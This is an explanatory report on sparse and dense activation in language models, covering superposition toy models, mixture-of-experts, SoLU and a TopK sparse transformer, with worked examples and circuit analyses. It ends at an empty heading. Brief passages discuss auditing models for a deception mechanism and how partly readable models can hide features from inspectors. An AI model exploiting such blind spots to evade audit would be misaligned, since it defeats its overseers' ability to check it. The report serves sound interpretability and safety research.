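# Sparse and dense activation in AI models: effects on interpretability, energy use and safety auditing

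## What dense and sparse mean in a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. "Dense" and "sparse" describe how much of the network is involved in that calculation. In a dense model, almost every stored number is nonzero and is used on every input, while in a sparse model, many stored numbers are zero or many parts stay idle on any given input. Engineers pursue sparsity mainly because skipping the idle parts saves time and electricity. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why a model produces the output it does, pursue it because a calculation with fewer parts should be easier to follow. But "sparse" covers several different arrangements, and a result about one may not hold for another.

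The networks in this report are mostly language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers (a vector), transforms that vector many times, and then predicts the next token.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately. Most of a model's stored numbers sit in the feed-forward layers, as Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, point out, and most research on sparsity concentrates there. In its simplest form the layer computes

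output = W_out · f(W_in · x)

Here x is the token's vector, and W_in and W_out are grids of weights. A weight, or parameter, is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The layer multiplies the row by x, entry by entry, adds up the results and applies the function f to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input (the word also refers to the whole list of these numbers in a layer). Each neuron also has a column of W_out, which the layer multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as an input pattern that activates it, paired with a vector that it contributes when active.

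The activation function f strongly affects sparsity. ReLU, the older choice, is max(z, 0), so every negative sum z becomes exactly zero. SiLU, now more common, is z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It shrinks negative sums to small negative numbers and almost never returns zero.

Current models usually add a third grid, the gate:

output = W_down · ((W_up · x) ⊙ f(W_gate · x))

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a neuron's activation is now the product of two numbers. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up such layers, the SiLU version is still the most widely used, in model families such as Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. The simple formula is enough for what follows.

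### One small layer and four places for zeros

Take a layer with two numbers coming in, two going out, and four neurons in between. The input is x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Input weights | Output weights | Weighted sum | Activation with ReLU | Activation with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 2.86 |
| B | (1, −3) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| C | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | −3 | 0 | −0.14 |
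| D | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

With ReLU only A and D contribute, and the output is 3 · (1, 2) + 1 · (3, −1) = (6, 5).

Half the neurons are silent, so the activation sparsity on this input is 50%, even though all 16 weights are nonzero. Which neurons are silent depends on the input. If x changes to (−2, −1), every sum changes sign, so B and C fire and A and D are silent.

With SiLU, almost no activations are exactly zero. Lomeli and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter dense model with each function and found that 94.8% of activations were zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Part of the ReLU figure comes from dead neurons, which have stopped responding to any input. The SiLU model did slightly better on benchmarks, averaging 0.454 against 0.441. Some recent models still produce many exact zeros. Nemotron-H-8B uses a squared ReLU, and *BitSparse*, a 2026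 paper on storing activations compactly, reports that the model's activation sparsity averages 92.7% and varies very little between batches of text.

For SiLU models, researchers look for activations near zero instead of exact zeros. Setting B and C to zero in the SiLU version of the example changes the output only from (5.04, 4.86) to (5.05, 4.98). *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures sparsity as the largest share of activations that can be set to zero, smallest first, while the model keeps 99% of its performance. Unlike a count of exact zeros, this figure depends on how much performance loss the researcher accepts.

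Zeros can also come in blocks. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with several feed-forward networks side by side, the experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the standard formula:

y = Σ g_i(h) · E_i(h), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores

Here h is the token's vector, E_i(h) is the output of expert i, and g_i(h) is the weight the router gives it. Suppose neurons A and D form one expert, and B and C form another. The router scores the A–D expert by adding the two input numbers, and the B–C expert by the negative of that sum. For x = (2, 1) the scores are 3 and −3, so with k = 1 only the A–D expert runs, and the output is still (6, 5). Not counting the router's weights, the layer stores 16 weights (its total parameters) and uses 8 (its active parameters). The output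 depends on how the neurons are grouped. If A shared an expert with B, running that expert alone would give (3, 6), because D's contribution would be missing.

For each token, the router in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B chooses 10 of 512 experts, and 17 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters are active. The model is one of eight in Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*.

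Weight sparsity puts the zeros in the weights themselves and keeps them there for every input. Suppose each neuron in the example keeps one input weight and one output weight:

- A has input weights (1, 0) and output weights (0, 2).
- B has (1, 0) and (−1, 0).
- C has (0, 1) and (2, 0).
- D has (1, 0) and (3, 0).

Eight of the 16 weights are now zero. For x = (2, 1) the activations are 2, 2, 1 and 2, so every neuron fires, and the output is (6, 4). The network now computes a different function, but it is easy to trace because each neuron depends on one number and affects one number. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights constrained to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

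The remaining option leaves the model alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, which researchers train afterwards to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov and colleagues it computes

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

where x is now the vector to be rewritten, x̂ is the reconstruction, the two b terms are learned constants, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Give the example layer a dictionary of five directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let K be 1. The best available description of the output (6, 5) is 5.5 · (1, 1) = (5.5, 5.5). Four of the five dictionary entries are zero, and the description is slightly wrong. At a more realistic size, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 dictionary entries.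 The model underneath stays exactly as dense as it was, and computing the translation is extra work.

### Why one kind of sparsity does not bring another

The kinds of sparsity are only loosely connected, as counts for each version of the example layer show. These counts again use x = (2, 1) and leave out the router's weights.

| Version of the layer | Nonzero weights | Neurons that run | Neurons with a nonzero activation |
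|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 of 16 | 4 | 2 |
| SiLU | 16 of 16 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU, one of two experts chosen | 16 of 16 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU, half the weights zero | 8 of 16 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU, dictionary added afterwards | 16 of 16 | 4 | 2 |

The mixture-of-experts version has no zero weights. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues class real mixture-of-experts models as "weight-dense" because almost all their weights are nonzero, even though most are unused for any one token. A model that engineers consider among the sparsest can therefore count as dense in an interpretability paper.

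The number of experts a model chooses doesn't determine how many neurons are active inside them. In the example, both neurons of the chosen expert fire. Park and colleagues tested this on their eight models by silencing the weakest neurons within the active experts until benchmark scores fell to 95% of the original. The smallest model, Granite-1B-A400M, could lose only 26.5% of those neurons, while the largest, Llama-4-Maverick, could lose 90.8%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Szatkowski and colleagues, who use a stricter threshold of 99%.

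Two models can have the same sparsity ratio but unrelated designs. The main model that Korznikov and colleagues trained has 8,192 neurons per layer and lets 8 fire on each token, about one in a thousand, with no constraint on its weights. Gao and colleagues keep roughly the same fraction of their model's weights. Someone inspecting the first model has few active neurons to examine, though each has a full set of connections. The second model has few connections to examine, but many more neurons may be active.

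The kinds of sparsity are independent in that one can occur without the others, but they can influence each other, and designers can combine them. Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with mild activation sparsity, leaving one in four activations nonzero. They found that making the weights sparser also made activations sparser in the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They suggest expert sparsity as a possible further constraint.

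### Sparse features and sparse activation

"Sparse" is also used to describe features, which causes much of the confusion in this literature. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as past tense or the name of a character, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A sparse feature is rarely present. In the artificial data that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use in *Toy Models of Superposition*, feature i is zero with probability S_i and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At S_i = 0.99, the feature is missing from 99 inputs in 100. Language has many sparse features. The paper's example is a person with a modest public presence, whose name turns up in far fewer than one token in a million.

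Sparse features can produce dense neuron activations. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features, each present on 1% of tokens independently of the rest, and spreads each feature over 20 neurons. Each neuron then helps represent 200 features on average. The chance that all 200 are absent from a token is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. A typical neuron is therefore active on about 87% of tokens (ignoring cases where contributions happen to cancel), even though each feature is absent from 99% of them.

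A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that this works only if the overlapping features seldom occur together. Otherwise, the interference cancels the gain. Sparse features, which occur rarely, make superposition practical and so help explain why some neurons are hard to interpret. Sparse activation is one proposed remedy.

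### The claim that efficiency and readability come together

Elhage and colleagues noted that individual features are rare while neurons are often active, and predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. A model that ran only the neurons that fire could give each feature its own neuron with little extra computation, so superposition would lose much of its advantage. Neurons specific to German, for example, need not run on French text. Mixture-of-experts models partly work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought the idealised case was probably too optimistic and did not know how far the idea could go.

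hillz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of the argument in *Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition*. It starts from the brain, which by the post's figures uses about 5 megawatt-hours over 28 years (some 20 watts) and learns about 10,000 times more efficiently than a modern AI training run. The post attributes this to activity that is sparse and local, with different circuits at work on different tasks. Mixture-of-experts models appear as one small step along the same path. More segmented designs, hillz suggests, would weaken superposition and so might make models easier to "inspect, audit, constrain, and understand". The post also expects a cost, since experts that each see a narrow slice of the world can share less, and it asks whether a middle path exists.

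The claim under test is that brain-like, segmented computation would save energy and make models easier to inspect and govern. The post offers this as a conjecture, without an experiment to support it. For the factor of 10,000, it links to a report about the brain's computing power but gives no calculation. Its opening description of frontier models as uniformly dense is out of date, since Park and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts as the standard for leading language models. This helps in that researchers already have models with some segmentation to examine.

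The post's analogy with the brain has some support, but the post oversimplifies it. A brain uses less energy if it activates only a small fraction of its neurons for any task, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this as one explanation for why brains are modular. But the same paper finds that language models, which have no metabolism, also develop largely distinct sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. If so, segmentation can develop without pressure to save energy, and language models have some of it before anyone builds it in.

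The problem with the claim is that "segmented" could refer to silent neurons, unchosen experts or absent connections. The claim holds only if at least one of these delivers both benefits in the same model. There are early reasons to doubt this. Korznikov and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models among designs that cut computation without aiming at interpretability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which presents the weight-sparse models to a general audience, concedes that dense models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy.

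"Easier to inspect" also needs a testable definition. An inspector wants parts whose meaning stays the same from one input to the next. A neuron described in *Towards Monosemanticity* lacks this property, since it was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An inspector also wants explanations that predict behaviour on untried inputs. For example, Gao and colleagues worked out how a small model counts brackets and used that explanation to construct inputs that fooled it.

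## Why dense networks are hard to read

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons in dense networks is superposition, but this is hard to check in a full-size model because nobody has a list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks whose features they could choose, to see how the networks learned to represent them.

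### Two features in one dimension

Their toy model squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of features, not the token vector of the previous section. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the direction it used to store it. The b terms are learned constants, called biases. Training minimises the loss

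L = Σ I_i · (x_i − x_i′)²

summed over features and inputs, where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts.

The smallest interesting case, ignoring biases, has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and an active feature takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. If the features share the dimension with weights +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the model reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

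| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | (0, 0.4) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both reconstructions are then off by the smaller of the two values, s. The chance that both values exceed t is (1 − t)², so s has density 2(1 − t) at t, and the average of s² is the integral of 2t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The two squared errors together average 1/3 when both features are active, so sharing adds an average squared error of p²/3 overall.

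The network can instead drop the second feature by using weights 1 and 0. It then recovers x₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for x₂, so its squared error is x₂². Since x₂ is active with probability p, and x₂² averages 1/3 when it is, the expected squared error is p/3.

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, whereas sharing causes one only when both features appear together. As p falls, these coincidences become rare much faster than the features do. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.033 for dropping and 0.0033 for sharing. The ratio of sharing's error to dropping's is p, so at p = 0.01 sharing produces a hundredth of the error.

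The ReLU is essential because without it, the input (0.6, 0) would come back as (0.6, −0.6), and the error from sharing would be 2p/3, twice the error from dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version of the model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Sharing is not always the best option. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes another solution that Tom McGrath found for this bias-free case. When both features are common and important, the weights can both settle near 0.71, so that the network returns the average of the two values for each feature. With the distribution used here, averaging gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from sharing when p exceeds 4/7. Sharing is still better for rare features. At p = 0.1, averaging gives a loss of 0.031, about nine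 times the loss from sharing.

### Ignoring, sharing or dedicating a dimension

The best choice also depends on how important each feature is. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing the dimension gives an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6, dropping the second feature gives I·p/3, and dropping the first gives p/3. When I is 0.1, sharing is better than dropping the second feature only if p is below about 0.18. Above that, representing the second feature isn't worth the interference it causes. When I is 10, the threshold is again about 0.18, but above it the loss is lowest when the first feature is dropped and the whole dimension represents the second.

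The best of these three options changes abruptly. When I = 0.1, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 as p falls below 0.18. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics. They trained ten networks for each combination of rarity and importance, and the results broadly matched the calculated boundaries.

Larger toy models have more ways to share. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

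D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum, which includes feature i itself, measures how much all the features overlap with it. In the two-feature example, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, overlap by −1/2 with each other, so each has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1. According to Shi and colleagues, these fractions can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions. They also warn that D describes only geometry. It doesn't measure how accurately a network can recover a feature, or whether the network uses it.

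In a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the fraction of a dimension each feature occupied clustered at certain values as features became rarer, instead of varying smoothly. These values included 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to features arranged as tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. In another experiment, five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When one became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regular geometry is specific to the toy model.

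Later work supports the basic result. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analysed a close relative of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as t³. They proved that with d hidden dimensions and very rare features, the largest possible reduction in loss grows as p·d³ when features share dimensions, compared with p·d when they don't. For d = 10, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constant factors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that when features are identical, narrow toy models learn to represent some and discard the rest, even though all are equally useful, while wide models represent them all.

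### What sharing costs an inspector

In the two-feature network, h = 0.2 could mean that the first feature is present at 0.2 and the second is absent, or that they are present at 0.6 and 0.4. If h is 0, both could be absent or both could be present at equal strength. No analysis of h alone can distinguish these cases. When features are rare, it is usually safe to assume that only one is active. At p = 0.1, this assumption fails on about one in 19 of the inputs where either feature is active. But an inspector can use this assumption only after learning which features share the dimension, and in a trained language model this is unknown.

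Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, which predicts the feature's value from a weighted sum of activations, but this simple test can also miss a feature that is there. Shi and colleagues show that when two on/off features share a dimension, the best linear probe explains exactly half the variation in either one, however rare they are. The same holds for the features in the worked example, yet at p = 0.1 the network's own ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variation. A mediocre probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

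The hidden dimension in these examples has no activation function, so it isn't a neuron in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were common, each of the five most important had its own neuron. When each feature was active on 4% of inputs or fewer, the best solution represented each one with a pair of neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each neuron helps represent four features. Seeing one neuron fire then narrows the possibilities to four features, and a second neuron is needed to identify which one is active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem at full scale, where matching particular neurons to particular features becomes practically impossible.

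Partly polysemantic neurons can be more misleading than thoroughly mixed ones. In a further experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were moderately rare, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would mistake it for a monosemantic one, because the other features would show up only at weaker activations.

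Mixed neurons also make weights hard to interpret, since a connection between two of them may serve any combination of their features. For safety work, Elhage and colleagues are most concerned about whether an inspection can cover every feature. If each feature had its own neuron, an inspector could check each neuron and have some basis for claiming that a model has no mechanism for deception. With superposition, nobody knows how many features there are to check. Comparing a model's activations with those from known examples of deception also becomes unreliable, because unrelated features may point in partly the same direction.

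### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, while superposition is a theory about its cause. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and grantmakers for often treating the two as the same. The observation is well supported. The post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. But this doesn't establish why the explanations for the other neurons fell short, and some of those neurons may have no describable pattern.

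A rotation is enough to make neurons polysemantic, even without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, x₁ and x₂, by computing (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Each neuron depends on both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. An inspector only needs to find the right rotation to recover each feature exactly, in this case by adding or subtracting the two outputs and dividing by √2.

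A task can also call for mixed neurons. A small network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons then respond to x + y and x − y, so someone who varied x and y separately would think each neuron mixed two concepts. The mixing may instead be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights still sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and the pressure towards sparse activations then kept them there.

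The cause of polysemanticity determines which remedy can work. If a network has more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron. The post argues that long-studied methods for separating a small number of underlying variables therefore solve only the easier problem. Its author has no clear demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see.

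### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Feature dimensionality requires the directions W_i, which are unknown in a trained model. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount of superposition without them. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and work out p_i, the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to dictionary entry i. From these shares they calculate the entropy and the number of effective features:

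H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

F = e^H

The measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. If four entries have equal shares, F is 4, and in a layer of two neurons ψ is 2. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to about 2.6 and ψ to 1.3, because the weaker entries count for less. A value above 1 indicates that the layer holds more than it could without interference.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models, each representing 20 features with five neurons. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. When they compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, ψ rose to about 1 and no further, and more compression made the models fail. This fits the worked example, since such tasks use most of their features on every input, so having features share neurons helps little.

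An experiment with dropout also supports the distinction between polysemanticity and superposition. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to copy each feature across several neurons. This makes neurons more polysemantic, but in the experiment it cut the number of effective features by up to half. The proposed explanation is that the copies use up room that other features would have shared.

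The evidence is thinner for a real language model. Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and found the most superposition in an early feed-forward layer. The paper gives 5,600 effective features for this layer in one place and 10,000 in another, or roughly 11 or 20 per neuron. Both figures are far above one per neuron, but they depend on the autoencoder. In a separate test on a small network, the count kept growing with the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. The method also assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, which is part of what the superposition hypothesis claims. Bereska and colleagues recommend using ψ to compare networks, not to count features, and have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

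### What remains a hypothesis

The toy models prove that superposition can arise in ordinary training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from them only that superposition occurs in some situations. For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues rely on similarities to the toy models. Real layers, like toy layers, often contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and polysemantic ones. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. The theory predicts both patterns, but other causes could also produce them.

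Training a network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, does not always reduce superposition. Experiments on toy networks had suggested it would, because the networks' vulnerability to such inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. But when Bereska and colleagues tested image classifiers, the training reduced the number of effective features by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes and as much as doubled it on tasks with two.

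Researchers also disagree about whether small networks compute with shared features or only store them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that has to apply a ReLU to 100 rare features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that a network trained the ordinary way, by minimising squared error, mostly exploits a quirk of the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, and got a network that does compute in superposition. So even when the features are known, whether a network computes in superposition can depend on the training objective.

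It is also uncertain whether all features are single directions. Shi and colleagues cite language-model concepts that occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, which a count of directions would misdescribe. A better test would start from a network whose features are known. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a model without superposition, even one that performed poorly, would be a useful reference for studying normal models. They could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising hidden activations, but this raised the loss. Researchers have attempted the same on a larger scale by training language models to use few neurons at a time. They can then compress a sparse layer of such a model into a dense one and observe how its features change.

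## Language models trained to use few neurons at a time

One way to make a language model's neurons more readable is to change the activation function before training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic shortly before many of the same researchers published the toy models. They replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for a layer's neurons. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest sums get most of the total. Each sum is then multiplied by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress weak ones, and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). Multiplying by these shares also penalizes spreading a feature over several neurons. A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, but a feature spread evenly over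 four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Used alone, SoLU made neurons look more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed the performance problem by adding a step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this step, models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

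To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. LayerNorm without SoLU, tested in one model, gave about half the improvement. Three of the readable neurons responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

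### Why a partly readable model can mislead

LayerNorm can reverse SoLU's suppression. Suppose four neurons jointly represent a feature as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns it back into (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature with its own neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and then about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). The researchers read activations before LayerNorm, where the vector for the single-neuron feature is six times as long as the vector for the shared one. After LayerNorm the two are equally long, so the rest of the network receives both features at full strength.

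Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Some had their own neurons and were easy to see, while others were spread over many weak activations and had a large effect only when no strong neuron fired. As a check, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

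Hidden features are a particular problem when an inspector wants to show that something is absent. If an inspector finds no neuron for a topic of concern in an ordinary model, they know this proves little, because most neurons resist labelling. In a SoLU model, the topic could still be represented in the weak activations, but the same search looks far more conclusive because the inspector can label most of the neurons. Elhage and colleagues warned of a "false sense that one understands all the features". They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them interpret neurons they had previously made no progress on, especially in the first layers.

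They later also lost confidence in the readability measure, which relied on the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Such examples can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, as happened in the toy models, and SoLU is designed to make strong activations cleaner.

### Setting all but eight neurons to zero

The Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues released in 2026, sets weak activations to exactly zero, so there is nothing left for a later step to amplify. Its feed-forward layer computes

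MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

This is the basic feed-forward layer, with input weights V_in and output weights V_out, plus the TopK step that sparse autoencoders use, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier example of a four-neuron ReLU layer, neurons A and D had activations of 3 and 1. With K = 1, only A stays active, and the output changes from (6, 5) to 3 · (1, 2) = (3, 6).

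Every model in the study has five layers and represents each token as 256 numbers. Each layer has 256 · M neurons, where the width multiplier M is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Korznikov and colleagues trained one model for each of the 35 combinations on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. All the models used the same data in the same order and the same random seed. This makes them easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

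The main model (M = 32, K = 8) has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 8 are active on any token. The models without a limit serve as dense baselines. They also use ReLU, so some of their neurons are inactive too, but any number can be active at once.

Korznikov and colleagues scored readability automatically. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. Using only this description, it then sorted 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't, into those two groups. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing would give 0.5.

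| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width matters because a wider layer can give more features their own neurons. Width alone seems to help a little, but most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. The paper describes the sparse model as 43% better than the dense model of equal loss. The relative gap is larger when measured from the guessing level of 0.5, since descriptions of the sparse neurons scored 0.366 above guessing and those of the dense neurons scored 0.105 above it.

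The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another on the moral at the end of a story, and another on loud noises. They included weaker activations, which SoLU's readability test had left out. Most of the neurons shown in detail respond to related words at a tenth of their maximum strength, but there are exceptions. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases like "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but at a tenth of that strength it also fires on "that" and "it" in ordinary sentences. The automatic score may miss such cases because it samples strong activations more often than weak ones.

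### A circuit of 11 neurons

Readable neurons don't by themselves explain a prediction, so Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to the circuit step by step, keeping several candidate circuits at each step. Two ratios measure the result:

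F = P_circuit / P_full

C = P_ablated / P_full

P_full is the probability of "eat" in the intact model. P_circuit is the probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and P_ablated is the probability when only the circuit's neurons are set to zero. F measures faithfulness and should be close to 1. C measures completeness and should be close to 0, because removing a complete circuit should remove the prediction.

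A circuit of 11 neurons gave F = 0.956 and C = 0.198, meaning that the circuit alone predicts "eat" with a probability of about 0.94, and the model without the circuit predicts it with about 0.19. Removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect.

The circuit has three groups of neurons:

- In the first layer, some neurons fire on the words "for", "something" and "to".
- Other neurons in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger and to a named character.
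- Neurons in the last three layers make verbs more likely, and "eat" in particular.

To test the hunger neuron, the researchers set its activation to −5 times the normal value. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the neuron affects the output as expected from its label.

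The five layers contain 40,960 neurons, but no more than 40 can fire on one token. If each of the prompt's ten words is one token, at most 400 neurons fire during the prompt, and the circuit consists of 11 of them. The tests leave attention running normally, so the circuit explains what the neurons contribute but not how information moves between words.

For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The exception was a prompt about wrapping a gift in "colorful shiny" paper. Across all the prompts that reached 0.95, the median circuit size was 12 neurons, though one prompt, which ends in "door", needed 49. All the prompts had an easy answer to which the model already assigned a probability of at least 0.8.

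A faithful circuit can still miss much of what produces a prediction. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to reproduce "mirror", with F = 0.961. But removing them leaves 90% of the probability intact, because other neurons support the same word. An auditor who found the three neurons could correctly explain how the model can produce "mirror", but switching them off would barely change its behaviour. With 20 neurons per circuit, C was 0.2 or lower for 11 of the 16 prompts.

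### How much extra width sparsity needs

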